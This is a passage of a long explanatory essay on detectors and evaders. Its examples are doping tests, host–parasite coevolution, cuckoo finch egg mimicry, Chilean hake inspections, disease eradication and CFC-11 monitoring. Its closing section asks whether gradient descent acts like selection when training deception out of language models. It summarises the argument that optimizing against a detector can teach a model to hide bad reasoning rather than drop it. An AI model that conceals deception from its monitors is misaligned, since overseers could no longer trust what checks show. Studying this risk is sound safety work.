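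Neither model fits best in every case, but answers to a control question about vitamins and other supplements at the Pan-Arab Games support the higher figures. The method that gave 21.2% for doping in Daegu implies that only 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games had used supplements in the past year. The first survey's estimate was 70.1%, close to what other studies of elite athletes have found.

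Blood tests provide a check that does not depend on athletes' honesty. Faiss and colleagues analyzed samples from all the athletes in Daegu and compared the endurance athletes' results with those expected from people who did not dope and from people taking low doses of EPO. They estimated that 18% of the endurance athletes had used some form of blood doping.

*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used indirect survey methods. Its estimates are lower than Ulrich's for Daegu, but the studies included athletes well below world-championship level. Where researchers checked, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the survey instructions.

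| Evidence | Who or what it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | All samples in a year | About 1% |
| Blood values | Endurance athletes in Daegu, blood doping only | 18% |
| Counting survey, Petróczi and colleagues | Athletes in Daegu, past year | 21% |
| Counting survey, Ulrich and colleagues | Athletes in Daegu, past year | At least 37% |
| Yes-or-no survey | Athletes in Daegu, past year | 44% |
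| Pooled surveys | Competitors in multi-sport samples, past year | 14% |

The survey and blood estimates in the table vary widely, but all are far above the rate of positive tests. At least a fifth of the athletes in Daegu had probably doped in the previous year. The gap suggests that testing misses a lot of doping, but it doesn't show whether doping was becoming more or less common.

### Did doping fall?

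The share of positive tests is also a poor measure of what testing has done to doping. It rose from 1.26% in 2015 to 1.60% in 2016 because WADA had just banned the heart drug meldonium, according to Radio-Canada's *Le meldonium fait exploser les chiffres du dopage* (2017). By 2023 it was 0.80% (AthleticsAfrica, *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*). In 2024 it was 3.6% for India's anti-doping agency and 0.2% for China's, a gap that could reflect how much athletes dope, which athletes the agencies choose to test, or both. At the Paris Olympics that year, testers had found five positives among 4,150 athletes by mid-September (francetvinfo, *Paris 2024 : 39% des sportifs ont été contrôlés pendant les Jeux olympiques*, 2024).

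Faiss and colleagues expected the passport, which athletics adopted in 2011, to reduce blood doping by the 2013 world championships in Moscow. Their estimate of its prevalence fell only from 18% at the 2011 championships in Daegu to 15% in Moscow, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate fell from 22% to 12% among women and rose from 15% to 17% among men, but neither change was statistically significant. One unnamed country's estimate fell from 74% to 9%, while another's rose from zero to 27%. Rodchenkov then ran the Moscow laboratory that analyzed the 2013 samples. Its readings differed systematically from those in Daegu, so the researchers had to correct for this.

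The method also can't distinguish fewer dopers from smaller doses. It measures how far a group's blood values have shifted, as a fraction of the shift that low-dose EPO would cause. The result would be the same whether 20% of athletes had the full shift or 40% had half of it. The same problem applies to professional cycling, where extreme readings for young red cells became much rarer after the passport began.

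Performance is another clue. At the end of 2025, the women's world records in the shot put and discus still dated from 1987 and 1988, before unannounced testing became common. Steroids especially help women in these events, so the lack of new records suggests that heavy steroid use declined. But East Germany and the Soviet Union also collapsed soon afterwards, ending their state sports programs. Cycling times are also hard to interpret. In the 2024 Tour de France, the fastest riders climbed to Plateau de Beille faster than anyone had in the 1990s, when EPO use was widespread, but they also had better bikes, food and training.

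People inside cycling also disagreed about how common doping still was. TimesLIVE's *Cyclists hooked on dope* (2015) reported that one told the 2015 commission that 90% of professional riders were still doping, while others thought the figure was far lower. Channel 4 quoted the commission's general conclusion that doping had become less common or that its "performance gains are smaller". The commission also found that riders could now at least be competitive without drugs.

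The evidence suggests that testing reduced the heaviest doping. Whether it reduced the number of athletes who dope is much less certain, and no comparable series of surveys exists to settle the question for 2026. In the survey *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, admitted doping was no more common in the sports considered most at risk. Athletes in those sports typically face the most tests, which may have deterred them, but they may also have been less willing to admit to doping.

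### Are smaller doses a failure?

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the 2015 report. An article in The Conversation cited small doses as proof that the passport had failed to deter dopers and argued for lifting the ban on doping. In a 2015 post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a supporter of legal doping under medical supervision described the result as close to harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous without necessarily stopping it.

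Smaller doses are probably safer. Too many red cells thicken the blood, which raises the risk of clots and high blood pressure (Chlebowska, Michalak et al., 2026, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*). A limit on how far blood values can rise should therefore prevent some of the worst harm. But that benefit could shrink if more athletes doped because small doses seemed safe. If the average dose fell by half while the number of dopers rose by half, total use would fall by only a quarter.

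Fairness is harder to restore, because small advantages decide races. Suppose heavy doping once made a runner 5% faster, and the doping that now escapes detection makes a runner only 1% faster. In a 27-minute race, 1% is still about 16 seconds, which is often enough to change who wins. But a clean runner who is naturally 2% faster than a doped rival would have lost before and would now win.

So the shift to smaller doses improves health and fairness, even though it falls short of ending doping. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said in November 2026 that doping can never be fully eliminated (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*).

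## Does it help if the detector changes along with the evader?

Cycling's 50% limit on red blood cells was a static detector, one that stays the same while its target adapts, so riders had to learn only once how much EPO they could take. Drug testing as a whole is a coevolving detector, because laboratories have repeatedly revised it in response to what athletes did. The biological passport adjusts its limits to each athlete, but it coevolves only if someone revises it when athletes find a way around it.

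In biology, detectors that keep changing have mixed results. Each change works against evaders that adapted to the old version, but it can also favor evaders that are good at changing.

### Escalation and cycles

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species have to keep evolving just to survive, because their enemies keep evolving too. His idea is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. Both sides may change a lot while neither gains on the other. An anti-doping laboratory in that position could introduce new tests every year and still catch the same share of dopers.

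*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes several forms of coevolution. In one, an escalating race, both sides push a trait further in the same direction. For example, camellias evolve thicker fruit walls, and the weevils that drill into the fruit evolve longer snouts. A weevil that can get through a thick wall can also get through a thin one, so going back to thin walls wouldn't protect the plant.

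Hosts and parasites can evolve in a cycle in which old forms return. Parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common, so that type becomes rarer while another spreads. Once the parasites have adapted to the new type, they are worse at infecting the old one, which can then become common again. Freshwater snails and their parasitic flatworms seem to follow this pattern.

Whether the two sides escalate or cycle depends partly on how much resistance burdens the evader. When bacteria and a virus evolve together in rich broth, the bacteria come to resist more forms of the virus, and the virus comes to infect more forms of the bacteria. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is a greater burden, the same two species cycle. Even in broth, escalation eventually gave way to cycling as the burden of resistance grew.

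A laboratory that adds each new drug test to its old ones is in an escalating race with athletes who dope. If it drops an old test to pay for a new one, athletes can go back to the drug that the old test detected. Even old records can help, as they did when testers recognized the steroid norbolethone.

### Experiments that held one side still

Researchers can test how a changing opponent affects evolution by stopping one side from evolving. Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues did this with a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* (2010). The bacteria correspond to the detector here, since they can change in ways that keep the virus out.

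The researchers started 12 identical cultures and moved a sample of each to fresh broth every two days, 12 times in all. In six cultures they transferred both the bacteria and the virus, so both could evolve. In the other six they killed the bacteria before each transfer and gave the virus fresh bacteria of the original strain. They then sequenced the viruses.

| | Viruses on constant bacteria | Viruses on coevolving bacteria |
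|---|---|---|
| Genetic distance from the original virus | 11.1 | 22.7 |
| Average number of mutated sites | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Share of genetic variation that lay between cultures | 6% | 45% |
| Typical number of viruses per milliliter | 32 million | 25 million |

Viruses facing coevolving bacteria evolved about twice as far from their ancestor as viruses on constant bacteria. Most of the extra change was in genes that help the virus attach to a bacterium, as one would expect if the bacteria's defenses were driving it. Viruses that had evolved on constant bacteria could not infect any of the coevolved bacteria, so the bacteria's changes worked very well against viruses that hadn't evolved alongside them. But the viruses that had faced those changes all along survived, and their numbers were not significantly lower than those of viruses on constant bacteria. The comparison of numbers is imperfect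 because the constant cultures received fresh, vulnerable bacteria at every transfer.

The viruses on constant bacteria also evolved in much the same way in every culture, whereas those on coevolving bacteria evolved differently from culture to culture and could infect different sets of bacteria. Studying one coevolving culture would therefore have revealed much less about the others. By analogy, revising a detector could make evasion more varied and harder to catalog.

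In many similar experiments, the bacteria became resistant in a way the virus could not overcome. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that early studies typically saw between half a cycle and one and a half cycles of defense and counter-defense before this happened. Bacteria can become resistant by losing or altering the molecule the virus attaches to, while the virus has to gain the ability to attach to something new, which is usually harder. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, cites an estimate that a virus with the necessary mutation would take more than seven years to appear in one small laboratory vessel. Some viruses survived anyway because the film on the vessel's walls protected vulnerable bacteria. When researchers prevented the film from forming, the virus died out.

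Whether it helps to change the detector along with the evader depends heavily on the evader's ability to produce new variants, as an experiment with worms shows. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* can fertilize its own eggs or mate with a male (outcrossing), which mixes the genes of two parents. In *Running with the Red Queen: Host-Parasite Coevolution Selects for Biparental Sex*, Morran and colleagues (2011) exposed these worms, the evaders, to a bacterium that infects them and takes the detector's place.

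A Schooner of Science's *the red queen sex and nematode worms* reports that when the bacterium could not evolve, outcrossing rose at first and then fell back to about 20%, the same level as in worms never exposed to it. When the bacterium evolved along with the worms, outcrossing stayed significantly more common. Worms that could only fertilize themselves died out within 20 generations, but worms that had to outcross survived.

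So a changing opponent wiped out the worms that produced little variety, and among worms that could either self-fertilize or outcross, it favored outcrossing, which produces more variety. The effect seems to require a dangerous opponent. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) concluded in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* that only highly virulent parasites keep outcrossing common.

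Evolving alongside a detector can hold an evader back even if neither side wins. *Osmotic conditions shape fitness gains and resistance mechanisms*, a 2026 study of the bacterium *E. coli* and the virus T4, found that each became fitter when it evolved alone. When they evolved together, the gains were smaller, and in some cases fitness fell. A detector that keeps changing might similarly prevent evaders from perfecting anything else.

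It may also help to revise a detector against several kinds of evasion at once. In *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification*, Betts, Gray and colleagues found that bacteria facing a variety of viruses evolved more general resistance, and the viruses became less infective. Their coevolution also shifted from repeated cycles towards an escalating arms race.

### Birds that vary their own eggs

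The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in the nests of other species, such as the tawny-flanked prinia. A prinia that recognizes the foreign egg throws it out; otherwise it raises the cuckoo finch's chick. Cuckoo finches have evolved eggs that resemble those of their hosts. But different host females lay eggs with different colors and markings, a defense that doesn't depend on sharper eyesight because it leaves no single pattern for a cuckoo finch to copy.

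Another host, the zitting cisticola, lays eggs that fall into six types to the human eye. If the six were equally common and a cuckoo finch couldn't choose a nest to suit its egg, the egg would match the host's type only one time in six, however good the imitation. If one type made up 40% of nests, cuckoo finches that copied it would match 40% of the time. Hosts that laid that type would then lose more of their young, the type would become rarer, and the advantage of copying it would shrink.

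The defense can work even against excellent mimics. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found in *When perfection isn't enough* that it protects the fork-tailed drongo from the African cuckoo, whose eggs are very close copies of drongo eggs. A cuckoo's egg may look exactly like a drongo egg but still differ from the eggs of the drongo whose nest it is in.

Genetic research by the zoologist Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues suggests why cuckoo finches have trouble keeping up. A female inherits her egg pattern from her mother, on a chromosome that only females carry. This lets daughters of a prinia specialist lay prinia-like eggs even if their father came from a cisticola nest. But the pattern genes on that chromosome don't mix with the father's, so new combinations are slow to appear. Prinias inherit pattern genes from both parents, and each generation reshuffles those genes. *Visual complexity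 of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* suggests this is one reason cuckoo finch eggs have simpler patterns than prinia eggs. Another possible reason is that cuckoo finches started evolving egg patterns later, since their closest relatives lay plain white eggs.

The inheritance that preserves the cuckoo finch's disguise therefore also makes the disguise hard to change. The worms that could only fertilize themselves had a similar weakness.

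Prinias nevertheless overlook a reliable clue, the fine scribbles that their own eggs have and cuckoo finch eggs lack. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* reports an experiment in which prinias rejected cuckoo finch eggs with painted-on scribbles about as often as those without. The clue may have stayed reliable because prinias don't use it. If they began to reject eggs without scribbles, cuckoo finches that happened to lay scribbled eggs would have an advantage.

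### Fish inspectors in Chile

People can adapt within weeks. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when this overfished species breeds, but vendors at street markets went on selling it. In 2015 the fisheries agency let researchers randomize where and how it enforced the ban. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes the trial, which covered 106 groups of vendors that each rotate between several markets during the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the groups and could confiscate the hake and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

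Some groups got visits on a fixed schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, and others got them on varying days. Independently of the schedule, some groups got one visit a week and others got more. In some towns the agency also sent residents letters and put up posters asking them not to buy hake in September. To measure sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers, who asked for hake even when none was on display.

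Sales fell even in markets with neither measure, and the table shows how much further they fell in markets with one or both. The cost figures rely on rough estimates of how many fish a stall sells.

| | Extra fall in the share of stalls selling hake | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | 6 percentage points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | 19 points | $4.51 |
| One visit a week | 16 points | $4.13 |
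| More than one visit a week | 7 points | $17.79 |
| Information campaign alone | 13 points | $4.98 |

Unpredictable inspections worked significantly better than predictable ones (p = 0.036), and predictable inspections may have had no effect. Vendors seem to have learned which markets the inspectors visited and sold hake at the others. The evidence for this explanation is weaker because inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit.

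Vendors also found ways to sell during an inspection. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors tended to allow it. Many vendors admitted to the disguised shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

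By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected markets were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. But most stalls in those markets weren't selling hake at all, so, as in the weeded field, this high share doesn't mean that enforcement had failed. Of all stalls there, about 7% sold "frozen" hake and 3% sold it hidden. Still, counting only fish on display would have made inspections look more effective than they were. Where there were inspections but no information campaign, the extra fall was 18 points for fresh hake on display and 13 points for hake in any form, which was not statistically significant.

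More frequent visits seemed to work less well, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that each visit makes vendors more afraid of the next one but also teaches them what inspectors overlook. In their simulations, frequent inspection does worse for a while, then better once vendors under both schedules have learned the loopholes. The trial lasted only a month, which is too short to show whether frequent visits would eventually work better.

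The information campaign reduced demand for hake and did not lead vendors to hide anything, since keeping the fish in a cooler behind the counter doesn't help when fewer customers want it. In terms of the five conditions for hidden variants to keep growing, the campaign made the underlying trait less profitable, whereas inspections left the profit in place for any vendor who could avoid a fine. The government expanded the campaign the next year because it judged that vendors might find further ways around inspections.

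### When revising the detector helps

To help, a revised detector has to arrive before the hidden variant takes over. Suppose that each time the farmer in the weeded field learns to recognize the current look-alike, a new kind starts at 1% of the weeds. If the farmer learns after every weeding, look-alikes never exceed 8%, but if learning takes three weedings, they reach 88% each time. Replacement malaria tests were slow by this standard, since WHO added them to its list about ten years after Eritrea withdrew its old tests.

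The new version of the detector should also depend on something the old one didn't. If an inspector learns to look in the cooler behind the price board, the vendor can move the hake to a van. A test of whether "frozen" fish is fresh would be harder to get around, because it would work wherever the vendor kept the fish. Unless the old checks remain in use, evaders can return to methods those checks used to catch.

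Unpredictability helps even when nobody knows what the evaders are doing. Prinias' varied eggs help protect them even if they haven't discovered the latest cuckoo finch pattern, and Chilean inspectors got better results by changing the days of their visits while searching the stalls in the usual way. In theory, random timing also helps when inspectors have enough visits to deter violations everywhere. But it doesn't reveal fish that inspectors have learned to ignore.

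To revise a detector in the right direction, someone has to find out what it misses. The shoppers in Chile noticed the false claims about frozen fish early enough for the researchers to start recording them systematically. They could do so partly because vendors had no reason to fear the shoppers. The researchers never told the agency which vendors had sold the shoppers hake, so their reports led to no fines. If inspectors had used those reports to punish vendors, they would have caught more vendors at first, but vendors would soon have become wary of unfamiliar customers.

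## When has finding and removing a trait eliminated it?

People with smallpox could not easily hide the rash on their faces, unlike the fish vendors in Chile, who could hide their hake in a cooler. The severe form of the disease killed about 30% of those who caught it. Health workers eliminated smallpox largely by finding patients and vaccinating the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

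### Smallpox and its visible rash

WHO first asked countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people against smallpox. This worked in some places and failed in others, probably because the unvaccinated were clustered together. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* gives the example of Central Java, where more than 95% of the 23 million inhabitants had been vaccinated by 1969. The region still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Some campaigns raised their totals by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly.

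From 1967 the smallpox program focused more on surveillance and containment. Health workers looked for new cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated and quarantined their contacts. A single dose gave lasting protection, so the virus soon ran out of people to infect near each patient. At one point, India alone had more than 150,000 people searching for smallpox, and *Smallpox Eradication* reports that they found thousands of unrecorded outbreaks.

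Some simple arithmetic shows how thorough the search has to be. Suppose each patient would infect three others, and containment prevents 80% of the spread from every case the searchers find. In each round of infection, the number of cases is multiplied by:

3 × (1 − share of cases found × 80%)

If the searchers find every case, the multiplier is 0.6, and 1,000 cases fall to less than one in 14 rounds. If they find three-quarters of cases, the multiplier is 1.2, and the outbreak grows. They need to find about 83% to stop it from growing.

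Such a high share was achievable with smallpox. The virus infected only humans, did not linger in people who recovered, and caused a disease that was easy to recognize, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020). A table in *Smallpox* lists no carriers without symptoms. Patients could infect others before the rash appeared, but there was too little of this early spread to defeat the eradication campaign. A model in *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* found that more early spread leads to larger epidemics.

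Variola minor, a strain that killed only about 1% of patients and left fewer scars, was the closest thing to a hidden variant. The severe strain died out first, in Bangladesh in 1975, and the mild one lasted two years longer in the Horn of Africa. Selection against conspicuous cases could have produced that order, but so could geography, since the mild strain was circulating in a region of war and nomadic herding. The mild strain still caused a rash, and the same vaccine worked against it. Meyer and colleagues also note that the virus's genome changes slowly, which left few new variants for selection to act on.

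### Polio and Guinea worm

Polio has no animal host either, but most infections cause no symptoms, and only about one in 200 causes paralysis. The chance that 100 infections leave nobody paralysed is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so health workers who look for paralysed children will miss most outbreaks of that size. Because campaigns can't rely on finding patients, they try to vaccinate every young child, whether or not there is a known case nearby, and laboratories test sewage for the virus. This approach has eradicated two of the three types of wild poliovirus, but the third still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

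Guinea worm is easy to see in people because the adult female, which can grow to a meter long, emerges painfully through the skin. When the patient steps into a pond, the worm releases larvae. Tiny crustaceans swallow the larvae, and people catch the parasite by drinking the water. *Guinea Worm Eradication* notes that there is no vaccine, cure or diagnostic test. Villagers instead filter their drinking water and keep patients out of ponds. Human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 13 in 2022.

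The campaign to eradicate guinea worm began in the belief that animals rarely caught it. Chad had reported no human cases for a decade when a monitoring mission found ten in 2010, and in 2012 the country reported infected dogs. In 2020 it recorded 12 infected people, 1,507 dogs and 61 cats, according to *Assessment of the Chad guinea worm surveillance information system*. *Population genomic evidence that human and animal infections in Africa come from the same populations of Dracunculus medinensis* shows that people and animals share the parasite, so clearing it from people alone would leave a source of new infections.

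The dogs' share of infections would have risen as human cases disappeared even if the campaign had not driven the worm into dogs, just as bed nets raise the share of mosquito bites that happen outdoors. Health workers also began to look harder for infected animals, so some of the increase in recorded cases may come from better counting.

### Cattle with tuberculosis

To rid cattle of tuberculosis, vets inject a mixture of proteins from the bacterium into each animal's skin and look for swelling. Farmers must send reacting animals to slaughter. Because the mixture contains many proteins, the bacterium probably could not escape the test by losing just one, the way malaria parasites escaped a different test by losing the protein HRP2.

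Test-and-slaughter cleared bovine tuberculosis from many European countries but has been less successful where wild animals carry it. Britain had almost eradicated the disease from cattle by the late 1960s, but it later spread out of southwest England. Badgers are probably the main wild host there, but *A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling* reports that outside the traditional hot spots, the disease has spread mainly through the movement of cattle. In New Zealand, where the main wild host is the brushtail possum, 1,698 herds were once infected, and the country now aims to eradicate the disease from livestock and wildlife by 2055 (Sinclair, New and Neill (2023), in *Bovine TB in New Zealand*).

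Australia also had a wild host, the feral water buffalo, but still eradicated bovine tuberculosis. *Australia's colourful path to tuberculosis freedom* (Glanville, 2023) describes a 27-year campaign that ended when the country declared itself free of the disease in 1997. The last few known cases were found in 2002. Besides testing cattle, the campaign removed wild buffalo and feral cattle from infected areas. *Wild Animal Tuberculosis* notes that cattle and buffalo were the only two species that sustained the infection, and that buffalo were already considered a pest because they damaged wetlands. Killing them was therefore easier to justify than killing Britain's badgers, which are native.

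### A banned gas in the atmosphere

Factories once used CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010, and they reported that they had almost stopped by 2006. But stations in remote places also measure how much of the gas is in the air.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell only half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase but could not explain all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had also begun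 to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

The same year, *Blowing It*, a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, named China's foam industry as a source, with evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. Factory operators told the group that inspectors rarely came and that they could easily hide the gas from them (UPI, 2018). The trade publication Cooling Post reported that, according to one company's representative, local officials phoned ahead to warn of inspections.

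In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. There were too few stations near other possible sources to trace the rest.

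Chinese inspectors checked 1,172 companies, caught ten using CFC-11 and seized 29.9 tonnes of the illegal gas, which is 0.4% of the yearly increase in emissions that Rigby and colleagues traced to the region. A single seizure isn't directly comparable with a year's emissions, but anyone who relied on the inspections alone would have thought the problem was tiny.

Even so, global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about their 2008–12 level. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), who reported the drop in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, thought stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere was the likely reason. Park, Western and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

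Producers could relabel drums or shut down for an inspection, but the gas they had released would still be in the air. The stations couldn't identify individual factories, so inspectors still had to find them. But the measurements let governments judge the crackdown without relying on what inspectors found or producers reported.

This kind of monitoring detects emissions, not production, and much of the gas stays in foam for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimated that illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the amount stored in foam and equipment, which will keep leaking. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, argue that foam from before the ban was leaking more than people had assumed. Even with no illegal production, their model allows for emissions of up to 56,000 tonnes a year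 in 2014–18, compared with the 69,000 that atmospheric measurements imply. Illegal production may therefore have been smaller than first thought. But old foam can't easily explain why emissions fell by a quarter in one year, and Liu and colleagues accept that some illegal production took place.

The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected only about 0.5% to escape. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 3.6%. They calculate that these leaks, which can occur without anyone violating the treaty, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by seven years.

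### Nuclear tests move underground

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests, but the talks stalled over inspections on each other's territory. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty made those inspections unnecessary, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

Underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. But Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* reports that people's exposure to fallout began to approach natural levels, even though France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty therefore removed most of the trait if the trait was radioactive pollution, but mainly displaced it if the trait was the development of nuclear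 weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thought the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making testing more expensive.

### Foxes bred for calmness

Each of these campaigns tried to remove something harmful, but a breeding experiment in Siberia tested what else changes when people select animals for their behavior. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes that responded calmly to people. Researchers later bred a separate line from the most aggressive foxes. They score each fox by how it reacts to a gloved hand. In one recent study, tame foxes scored at least +4, aggressive ones −2.5 or lower, and unselected ones close to zero.

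The tame foxes also have a weaker physiological response to stress. This matters because a frightened fox that tolerated the hand might have scored well too. *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis* compared three groups of 11 foxes, including a tame group and an aggressive one. The stress hormone cortisol rose in all three groups under stress, but it rose least in the tame foxes and reached its highest level in the aggressive ones. Physiology therefore changed in whichever direction the breeders selected, which suggests that selection changed more than outward behavior.

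Breeding did not eliminate the stress response, however, and the evidence on the foxes' resting state is mixed. In the same study, the tame foxes' resting cortisol did not differ significantly from that of unselected foxes. An earlier comparison with ordinary Finnish farm foxes, described in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, found that the tame line had lower cortisol both before and after handlers caught and restrained the animals. Hybrids of the two had intermediate levels, as expected if the difference is inherited. Both studies were small.

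The foxes that Belyaev bred for tameness came from Canadian farm stock that breeders had already selected for docility for more than 50 generations, according to *Being a Dog*. Popular accounts often say instead that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs within a few decades. In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that some features often credited to the experiment, such as white patches of fur, already existed in Canadian farm foxes. Biologists also disagree about whether selection for tameness produces the physical traits that many domestic animals share. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* rejects that explanation.

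These objections do less to weaken the stress results, because the unselected foxes came from farms too, but they do make the results harder to generalize. Belyaev's first foxes probably already varied widely in how calm they were around people, so selection could favor foxes that really were less afraid. Another species, or truly wild foxes, might have had less of that variation.

### What the successes have in common

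The smallpox formula helps explain why some campaigns eliminated their target. A target dies out only if people remove it faster than it replaces itself, which depends on how much of it they can find. They find less when some forms are hidden, like silent polio infections, when coverage is incomplete, as in Central Java, or when the target has a refuge, like the dogs in Chad. If the detector measures something only loosely tied to the harm, the share it finds can also fall over time as the target changes. CFC-11 producers could deceive inspectors, but they could lower the readings at monitoring stations only by releasing less gas.

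To eliminate a trait, removal has to outpace replacement for every variant, not just on average. Suppose 990 of 1,000 infections are visible and shrink by 40% each round, while the other ten are hidden and grow by 20%. The total falls for eight rounds, to about 60, and for most of that time the campaign would look successful, but then the total starts to rise.

A campaign can make up for failing one condition by doing better on another. Australia removed a refuge where cattle tuberculosis could persist. Polio vaccinators can't see most infections, so they try to reach every child. Growers in Arizona had refuges that slowed resistance but also kept the pink bollworm alive, and they could give these up once sterile moths were used to slow resistance instead.

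The famous cases don't show how often elimination succeeds. Smallpox is famous because it is the only human disease people have eradicated, while many failed campaigns are known mainly to specialists. Small successes are also easy to overlook. A weed that dies out before it evolves a disguise leaves biologists no mimic to study, and a fraud that everyone abandons because it no longer works may leave no scandal to write about.

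Some failed eliminations also look like successes for years. Michigan's cattle officially became free of tuberculosis in 1979, but a hunter found an infected deer in 1994. To avoid declaring success too early, smallpox officials kept searching after the last known cases. They offered rewards to anyone who reported a smallpox case, and laboratories tested tens of thousands of samples from people with fever and a rash (*The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*).

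## Is gradient descent a form of selection?

To clear a country of cattle tuberculosis, vets slaughter the animals that react to the test and leave the rest of the herd alone. Developers trying to rid a language model of deception have only one set of weights, and gradient descent alters the model instead of discarding it. How useful weeds and microbes are as a guide to safety training depends on how much this difference matters. Writers on AI have argued about that for years, mostly by comparing training with evolution.

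### Arguments from evolution and breeding

*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by Yudkowsky on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, treats human evolution as the only known case of a search process producing general intelligence. Natural selection favored whatever spread people's genes, but people ended up wanting things like sex instead, which had much the same effect before contraception. Yudkowsky expects that training a model on an exact target by gradient descent likewise won't make that target the model's own aim, and that the gap may show only in situations unlike the training. He argues that a false belief is corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects a bad aim that produces good behavior on every test case.

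In the same list, he warns that optimizing against a detector partly improves a model's thoughts and partly hides the bad ones. This warning doesn't depend on evolution and should hold for any process that lowers the detector's reading. He doesn't give the proportions, so "partly" could describe a model that is 99% reformed or one that is 99% disguised.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution never trained human minds directly. It adjusted genes, the genes set up brains, and each brain learned from scratch. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small adjustment, and what the brain learned is lost at death, except for what culture passes on. Nobody trains AI like this, and Pope thinks that because the mechanism differs, human evolution shouldn't count even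 as an illustration.

Pope was mainly attacking the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while alignment methods fail, not the claim about detectors. The objection also barely weakens the comparison with barnyard grass. A weed doesn't learn its leaf shape, so weeding acted directly on the genes that produce it. But Pope's standard, that we should compare mechanisms instead of stories, is fair.

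Others think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders and AI developers both choose the environment and decide what to reward. On this view, dogs are an encouraging example. Training might work even better than breeding, since a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent computes which way to change every weight. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist adds that breeders can use only traits the animals already have. Developers can also supply billions of examples of the right output, whereas the only feedback in evolution was which genes spread.

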